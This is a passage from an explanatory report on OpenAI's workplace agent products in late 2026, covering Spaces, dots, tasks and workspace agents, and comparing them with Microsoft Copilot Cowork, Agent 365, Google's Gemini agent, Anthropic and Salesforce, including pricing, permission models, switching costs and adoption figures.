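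Spaces are shared places where people work alongside agents (Holt, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, 2026; Hale, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together*, 2026). Shipper (*Vibe Check*, 2026) compares the product to Google Drive and notes that it comes with ChatGPT's own apps for documents, slides and spreadsheets. A Space doesn't run a job on a schedule by itself, so it competes less with a workspace agent than with the SharePoint folder where the agent saves its reports. Enterprise members can share a whole Space with a team.

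@ChatGPT is an assistant that Enterprise members can mention or message directly in Slack and Microsoft Teams. An administrator writes its instructions and connects it to company tools, and OpenAI says the assistant can sometimes ask to use a person's own apps. @ChatGPT is one general assistant for the organisation, while a workspace agent in Slack has its own handle and a builder who can give it a narrow job. The two use different Slack apps, so an organisation that wants both has to set up both. Searching Slack from inside ChatGPT requires another connection, according to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*.

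Dots are personal agents that keep working when their owner isn't talking to them. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. People can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), also lists text messages and voice calls, and says that a dot learns its owner's preferences over time.

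A dot can also find work to do without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot detects that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. OpenAI first released dots to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise customers. On 2 December it extended them to Plus and Business Standard, and said they were on by default in Enterprise.

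Personal dots don't replace an agent that a whole department uses, but OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also announced specialist dots for organisations. Judging by their name, these may be closer to what workspace agents do. OpenAI is bringing specialist dots to Microsoft Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents.

| Product | Who maintains it | What starts it | Whose accounts it uses | Plans |
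|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace agent | Its owner and editors | A message, a schedule or other software | Each user's or a shared one | Business, Enterprise, Edu |
| ChatGPT Work | The person using it | A request or a task | That person's | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu, among others |
| Scheduled task | One person | A schedule | That person's | Free to Enterprise |
| Event-triggered task | One person | Activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | That person's | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Edu |
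| Team task | A team | A schedule or supported trigger | Connections approved for the team | Enterprise |
| @ChatGPT | An administrator | A mention or direct message | The company's, sometimes the person's own | Enterprise |
| Personal dot | One person | A message or the dot's own monitoring | Presumably that person's | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |

### One weekly update, set up three ways

Jonas manages Brightwell's move to a new warehouse. Every Friday he wants a post in the project's Slack channel that uses files in Google Drive to cover progress, blockers and next steps. OpenAI gives almost the same example for team tasks.

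If he builds a workspace agent, he connects Google Drive and Slack, writes the instructions and adds a schedule. The agent runs under his name. Posting in Slack is a write action, so unless he sets it to "Never ask", the update may wait for an approval that nobody gives. His colleague Mei can rewrite the instructions if he gives her editing rights.

Some parts of the agent still depend on Jonas, because OpenAI says editors can't set up custom MCP connections or transfer ownership. The agent can also answer questions between its Friday posts. If Jonas adds it to the Slack channel, with shared connections for its apps, Mei can ask it on Tuesday which building permits are still missing.

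A scheduled task is quicker to set up. Jonas describes the update and picks a time, and ChatGPT prepares and posts it using his own Drive and Slack accounts. If posting requires approval, the task pauses until he gives it. It also pauses if he deletes or archives the chat it belongs to, which he could easily do while tidying his sidebar.

If Jonas shares this task with Mei and she schedules her copy, the channel gets two updates every Friday, and these may conflict because she and Jonas have access to different files. If Jonas later changes his task to include the budget, Mei's copy stays the same. He can refresh the shared link, but only people who schedule a copy afterwards will get the change. Sharing works much better when each recipient has their own project and wants a similar update about it.

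A team task has one set of instructions and produces one post. Omar, the administrator, first sets up the company's connections to Google Drive and Slack, and the owner of the warehouse team enables them. Then Jonas and Mei can both change the instructions. A team task takes more preparation than a scheduled task, but the next team at Brightwell may be able to use the same connections.

| What happens | Workspace agent | Shared scheduled task | Team task |
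|---|---|---|---|
| Mei adds the budget to the instructions | The team's update changes once she publishes | Only her copy changes | The team's update changes |
| Ten colleagues want the update | One post | Ten posts, if each schedules a copy | One post |
| Jonas leaves Brightwell | Unclear, because the schedule runs as him | His task presumably stops, but copies continue | The team can keep maintaining it |
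| Brightwell moves to the Business plan | Still available | Still available | Not available |

A team task still has the confused deputy problem that Maya's agent had in Slack. OpenAI says the connected account determines what information a task can access and what actions it can take. If that account can open the warehouse lease but Mei can't, she could presumably edit the instructions so that the Friday post includes the rent. Omar should connect an account that can open only the project's files. He does have an advantage over Maya's colleagues, because an administrator configures the connection and a builder in a hurry can't connect a personal Drive instead.

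For Brightwell, the team task is probably the best choice if Jonas only wants the Friday post. The agent is better if people will also ask it questions, or if another program has to start it when the project data is ready.

### Where workspace agents stand in December 2026

OpenAI still offers workspace agents and doesn't appear to have announced plans to retire them or merge them with another product. Its product page was promoting them on 2 December. In mid-November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help index listed the article on workspace agents alongside one on managing dots.

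OpenAI has also kept developing workspace agents, adding joint editing and group sharing after June. When an owner shares an agent with a group, such as the support team, people automatically get access when they join the group and lose it when they leave. The owner no longer has to update the list of people by hand, which makes the agent somewhat easier to maintain as a team.

### Different needs, or a gradual move?

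These products may serve different needs. A team task repeats a job, and a dot helps one person. A specialist can build a workspace agent once for colleagues who wouldn't know how to write the instructions themselves. These colleagues can find it in a directory and use it with their own accounts, as the salespeople in OpenAI's walkthrough do with their calendars. The builder can also set approvals and constraints for each app.

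The differences between plans support this interpretation. Business customers don't have team tasks, so if OpenAI retired agents, those customers would lose the only product in the table that several colleagues can maintain together. OpenAI also added group sharing to agents, which would be odd if it were about to retire them.

The other interpretation is that OpenAI is moving team automation into ChatGPT Work and plugins. In April, OpenAI promised new triggers for workspace agents to start work automatically. Agents got an interface for other software, but the Gmail and GitHub triggers went to tasks in Work. OpenAI also promised support for agents in the Codex app, but its help article no longer mentions the beta plugin for editing them from Codex.

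Newer models have followed the same pattern. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex on 29 September, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, but its rate card for agent runs still lists only GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's advice to customers suggests the same. When it stopped most Enterprise workspaces from creating custom GPTs on 26 October, it told them to use Plugin Creator for "new reusable workflows", almost the same words it had used in April to promote workspace agents. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presented ChatGPT as a shared surface for people and agents, and Shipper concluded that OpenAI wants it to become an operating system for work. Tasks and plugins that people can use throughout ChatGPT fit that plan better than a separate sidebar section for building agents.

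From 23 July to 26 October, OpenAI's release notes for Enterprise and Edu contain no entry about workspace agents, although they cover changes as small as how ChatGPT handles long pasted text. This gap is weak evidence that development had nearly stopped, because OpenAI may have added joint editing and group sharing during those three months without announcing them in the notes. Both features arrived some time between June and late October.

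OpenAI is probably putting most of its new work on team automation into ChatGPT Work, tasks and plugins, while maintaining workspace agents for the customers who use them. The best evidence is the improved triggers and models, which agents could have used but apparently didn't get. Retiring the agents seems possible but not imminent, at least until Business customers have team tasks or something similar.

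If OpenAI does retire the agents, customers may not have long to move. When OpenAI announced the end of custom GPTs, it gave most Enterprise workspaces three months before the planned retirement date. Jonas can prepare by putting the procedure for his weekly update in a skill, because both agents and plugins can use skills. He would still have to rebuild the connections and the schedule, but he wouldn't have to work out again what the update should contain.

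## Rival workplace agents from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Salesforce

If OpenAI retired workspace agents, Jonas could also move his weekly update to another company's product. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Salesforce all offer agents for office work, but the products differ in who sets up an agent and whose files it can open.

### Microsoft: Cowork, Autopilot and Copilot Studio

Microsoft sells several agents under its Copilot brand. Copilot Cowork is the most similar to OpenAI's in the jobs it does, judging by those OpenAI advertised in April. A user describes a task, and Cowork carries it out across Microsoft's office programs, for example by writing a report in Word and posting it in Teams. It can also repeat a task on a schedule, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*.

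Cowork is a general assistant, so users don't have to build and publish it before using it. They can add up to 50 skills of their own, each in a text file in their OneDrive folder. If a whole team needs to follow one procedure, an administrator can deploy a plugin to that group. Cowork with plugins is much like the combination of ChatGPT Work and plugins that OpenAI now seems to prefer to workspace agents.

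Microsoft's Autopilot agent, formerly called Scout, keeps working while its user is away. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A new OS for work'* that the user gives it a name, a role and a goal, and that people can mention it in Teams and Outlook as they would a colleague. It has its own identity, memory and workspace in the cloud. Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou told customers that the autonomy that makes such agents useful also makes them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". Microsoft began releasing Autopilot to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, on 17 November, according to Spataro (2026) in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*.

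Copilot Studio is a separate tool for building agents, so it is closer to OpenAI's agent builder. Each new agent made with it automatically gets its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-ins. According to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*, administrators can see each agent there, review what its connections are allowed to do and inspect its sign-ins.

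### Whose permissions the agent uses

Cowork can open only what its user can open. If Tom asks Cowork about next year's plans for the mobile team, it searches with Tom's permissions and can't find the unshared plan in Maya's files. This avoids the confused deputy problem that Maya's workspace agent had in Slack. The disadvantage is that Cowork can't answer from a document unless the person asking already has access to it.

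An agent with its own identity works more like OpenAI's service accounts. Microsoft tells developers that such an agent signs in with its own credentials, has its own permissions and can send email from its own mailbox. Like a service account, it could still show Tom files he can't open himself.

### Agent 365

Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a system for tracking agents, including other companies'. It went on sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user a month, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents*. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) explains that each licence covers one person and every agent acting on that person's behalf. Brightwell would pay $450 a month for its 30 finance staff, however many agents they used.

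In November, Microsoft (2026) said agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Salesforce and others would also get Entra identities, with the rollout finishing in December. Administrators could then see who owns an agent and which tools it uses, and revoke its access.

This might give Omar the quick off switch he lacks in ChatGPT. But Microsoft lists OpenAI without specifying whether that includes workspace agents. Even if it does, revoking an agent's Entra identity might not stop it from using Google Drive, because that connection relies on Google's credentials. Omar would have to test this on a harmless agent.

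### Google, Anthropic and Salesforce

Google announced its Gemini agent on 8 October. *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) describes a single agent that answers questions, does office work and writes and runs code. It works inside Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Google's other office programs, with the same memory, skills and controls in each. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reports that it can also use Slack and Microsoft 365 and pass parts of a job to specialised agents. At the announcement, it was available only in private preview for enterprise customers.

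Anthropic's Claude Cowork is a general agent for office tasks that can reach Microsoft's programs through a connector. Its Claude Managed Agents service hosts agents that developers build. Neither is a direct equivalent of workspace agents, which let people who don't program build an agent for their colleagues.

Salesforce mainly sells software for managing customer records (CRM), and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. Salesforce also owns Slack, so when Maya puts her workspace agent in a Slack channel, she depends on both OpenAI and one of its competitors.

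### Workspace agents and Copilot Cowork side by side

Of these products, Copilot Cowork makes the most useful detailed comparison, because it is generally available and does many of the same jobs.

| | Workspace agents | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the work | A builder, for colleagues | Each user, with optional plugins from an administrator |
| Where runs take place | OpenAI's cloud | Microsoft's cloud, apart from tasks in the user's own browser |
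| Whose account it uses | Each user's or a shared one | The user's own |
| Approval by default | Before any write action | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email |
| Records | Compliance logs, on Enterprise and Edu | Microsoft 365 audit log and legal search tools |
| What the customer pays for | Tokens, in credits or dollars | Model use, information retrieval, tool calls and running time, on top of a Copilot licence |
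| Start of preview | 22 April 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| General availability | Probably 21 May 2026 | 16 June 2026 |

Microsoft describes its approval cards in more detail than OpenAI does. Cowork shows the content of an email, Teams message or meeting before the user approves it, so Priya could check the price in an email to Lena. Cards for riskier actions also show a risk level. A user can choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation. This should reduce approval fatigue, but it lets the person who is tired of the cards turn them off. In a workspace agent, only someone with editing rights can turn off approvals.

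Cowork also can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint. It can still edit them, so a bad instruction could ruin a spreadsheet.

Microsoft and OpenAI both charge in "credits", but the credits have different prices, so buyers can't compare credit counts directly. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) gives a pay-as-you-go price of $0.01 per Copilot Credit. At OpenAI's dollar rates, a workspace agent credit costs $0.04. A 60-credit task in Cowork would therefore cost $0.60, while a 23-credit run in ChatGPT would cost $0.92.

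To budget for Cowork, Microsoft suggests sorting tasks into light, medium and heavy. A light task uses a few sources and produces at most one output, while a heavy one draws on many sources and produces many outputs. If each of *N* people runs *a* light, *b* medium and *c* heavy tasks a month, and these cost *L*, *M* and *H*, the bill is

*N*(*aL* + *bM* + *cH*).

Suppose, for illustration, that light, medium and heavy tasks cost $0.50, $2 and $10 each. A team of 30 would spend $900 a month if each person ran 20 light tasks, five medium ones and one heavy one. One more heavy task per person would raise the bill to $1,200. The number of heavy tasks is therefore the first thing to estimate, and probably the hardest.

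Microsoft turned Cowork off by default and lets administrators set spending limits for the whole organisation, groups and individuals. Small companies also have reason to check their billing settings. Millward (2026) reports in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for eligible services on Copilot Business licences from 2 November.

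### One task across email, documents and a customer database

Suppose Lena's clinic has become an Acme customer, and she emails Priya to ask what adding two more sites would cost. An agent has to read the email, find the clinic's contract, check its account in the CRM, draft a reply and record the enquiry. Which supplier has the advantage depends largely on where Acme keeps its email, contracts and customer records.

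| Supplier | Email | Documents | Customer database | Office chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook | Word, SharePoint | Dynamics 365 | Teams |
| Google | Gmail | Docs, Drive | None comparable | Google Chat |
| Salesforce | None comparable | None comparable | Salesforce | Slack |
| OpenAI | None comparable | ChatGPT's document apps | None comparable | None comparable |
| Anthropic | None comparable | None comparable | None comparable | None comparable |

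Acme uses Gmail and Google Drive. If its CRM is Salesforce, Google's agent would already be built into Gmail and Drive, but Acme would need a way to connect it to Salesforce. An Agentforce agent would already have the customer record but would need connections to the email and the contract. A workspace agent would need connections to all three programs, and its builder would have to choose an account for each.

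A company that owns the software can build search and permissions into its agent. Spataro says Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data, and that customers add 90 billion emails and 10 billion files every week. With that much material, finding the right contract can be harder than reading it. Microsoft built Work IQ to select the information relevant to a task. Spataro claims it gives better answers than ordinary connections to the same data, but he is assessing his own company's product.

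Microsoft has also published a cost comparison in which its staff ran 12 prompts in Copilot Cowork and in Claude Cowork with the Microsoft 365 connector. Copilot Cowork was 30–40% cheaper per prompt on average. Both products used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference must have come from something other than the model, such as how much text each product retrieved or how Microsoft sets its prices.

That is modest evidence that owning the software is an advantage. The comparison included only 125 runs, and Microsoft chose the prompts, which involved data in its own programs. It calculated Claude's costs from public developer prices, which may differ from what a company pays under its Claude plan. Microsoft also didn't report whether the two products did the work equally well, so the cheaper answers may have been less accurate.

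The advantage is smaller for a company like Acme that buys software from several suppliers. Cowork works with files in OneDrive and SharePoint, so it would be a strange choice for a team whose contracts are in Google Drive. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large office suite or CRM to protect, which gives them a reason to connect to everyone's. But they depend on the owners of those products for access. If Google or Salesforce limited what outside agents could read, or charged more for it, Acme's workspace agent could get worse even if OpenAI changed nothing.

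### Who has the best models

OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the strongest models, but they also sell them to competitors, which reduces the advantage for their own agents. At its general release, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and Frontier customers could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Copilot can now choose a model for each task automatically, balancing quality, speed and cost.

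Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft had committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic had committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Anthropic also supplies the main models for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and competes with it through Claude Cowork.

Workspace agents don't even seem to run on OpenAI's own newest models, so a company that wants to use one of those models for a shared weekly job may have to use another OpenAI product.

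Microsoft is trying to depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic. In June it announced Cowork 1, a model adapted for everyday Copilot tasks at a substantially lower cost. If most office tasks don't need the strongest model, companies that own workplace software could use cheaper models for routine work and pay OpenAI or Anthropic only for the rest.

### What it would take to switch

If Brightwell wanted to move to another supplier after using workspace agents for a year, some parts of its agents would be much easier to move than others.

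| Part | What Brightwell would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reports saved in Google Drive or SharePoint | Nothing, if the new agent can open them |
| Instructions and attached files | Copy them |
| Skills | Copy them, probably with small changes |
| App connections, approvals and constraints | Rebuild and test them |
| Schedules | Set them up again |
| Links from other software | Rewrite them for the new supplier's interface |
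| Memory | Read through the notes and copy the useful ones |

Skills should be fairly easy to move between ChatGPT and Cowork, because in both they are mostly written instructions. On the Enterprise plan, Omar could also retrieve every agent's full configuration through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, which would be quicker than opening each agent.

The connections will take more work. In ChatGPT, a rule keeps an agent's email inside the company, but the new product may have no equivalent. If it doesn't, Omar would have to find another way to enforce the limit or give the new agent less access. He would also need to test the agents again, since a different model may interpret the same instructions differently.

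Memory is the easiest part to overlook. Over a year, Ana and her colleagues may have corrected the metrics agent dozens of times, leaving notes in many separate memory folders. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Hinchcliffe (2026) raises a similar concern about Microsoft IQ, which aims to let agents use and improve a company's working knowledge. He argues that technology chiefs have to decide who controls that knowledge. Ana can make a later move easier by keeping definitions and procedures in Brightwell's own documents rather than relying on the agent's memory.

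Whether a lower price would justify the move depends on how often the agents run. Suppose Brightwell has 12 agents, and moving and testing each one takes 15 hours of an employee's time at $60 an hour, for a total of $10,800. If the new supplier charged 35% less than $0.92 a run, Brightwell would save about 32 cents a run and need roughly 33,500 runs to recover the cost. If each agent ran once every working day, that would take almost 11 years.

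But an agent that handles 200 Slack messages a day at $0.92 each would repay its $900 share in two weeks, so it might be sensible for Brightwell to move only that one. These figures exclude the price of user licences, which Cowork also requires, and any errors during the change.

Microsoft promises that Agent 365 will manage agents from several suppliers in one system. That would reduce part of the cost of replacing an agent, because Brightwell could keep the same inventory and access rules, but it would then depend on Microsoft for both.

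### What the adoption figures measure

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many workspace agents customers have built, how many people use them or how often they run. At launch it named a few early testers, including Rippling, SoftBank Corp., Better Mortgage, the bank BBVA and the HR software company Hibob. That shows some large organisations were interested in April, but not whether they still use the agents.

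Microsoft has published much bigger numbers, saying in June that more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Copilot Cowork. But a company could presumably count if a handful of its employees had tried Cowork, and Microsoft did not disclose the product's regular users, completed tasks or revenue.

In November Microsoft said that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. That averages 250,000 new agents a day over 200 days. People are unlikely to have deliberately set up that many useful agents, and some registrations are probably automatic, because Agent 365 can copy in whole collections of agents from other companies' platforms. The figure also doesn't show how many agents still run, so it may include abandoned experiments.

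Neither figure is a market share, which would be hard to calculate because one customer can be counted several times. If Brightwell paid Microsoft for Cowork and used it with an Anthropic model, Microsoft could report a customer and Anthropic could report sales of its model. If Omar then registered the company's Salesforce agents in Agent 365, Microsoft and Salesforce would both include them in their agent counts.

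A buyer would learn more from three numbers it can collect itself: how many of its agents ran in the past month, how many people used the results, and how much of the work someone had to redo. OpenAI's analytics show runs and users, but the company has to measure the rework.

### Was the April launch significant?

Some April coverage treated workspace agents as an important step. VentureBeat argued that they made OpenAI's strategy concrete for teams already paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI had released AgentKit, a set of tools for developers, in October 2025. In February 2026 it released Frontier, a platform for managing agents in large companies, which is unrelated to Microsoft's programme of the same name. Workspace agents let ordinary employees build similar agents without code. Cole thought they could turn ChatGPT from a tool for individuals into a system that a team's work runs through.

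VentureBeat also pointed to Codex, because an agent that can run code can transform a table or reconcile two records, not just describe how to do it. This was an improvement over most custom GPTs.

Rivals arguably already sold much of what workspace agents offered. VentureBeat listed Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Google's Agentspace, Salesforce's Agentforce and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, and described them as different versions of similar ideas. Microsoft's customers had been trying Copilot Cowork for three weeks when OpenAI announced workspace agents. IDM's *OpenAI workspace agents target enterprise AI race* (2026) presented the launch as intensifying a competition in which Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already investing heavily.

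The second case is stronger as a judgement about the technology. Schedules, memory, connections to office software and approvals were not new in April, and OpenAI published no evidence that its agents did the work better. The launch mattered more for distribution, because it put a shared agent builder inside a product that many offices already used. Workspace agents also reached general availability almost four weeks before Copilot Cowork.

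That lead doesn't seem to have lasted. By November, Microsoft had made Cowork part of the main Copilot screen and started releasing Autopilot, and Google was testing an agent that works across its own programs and Microsoft's. OpenAI was putting its newer models and triggers into ChatGPT Work. Its rivals have also moved towards general assistants that can use a team's skills and plugins, so building a separate agent for each job may have been a short stage in these products' development.
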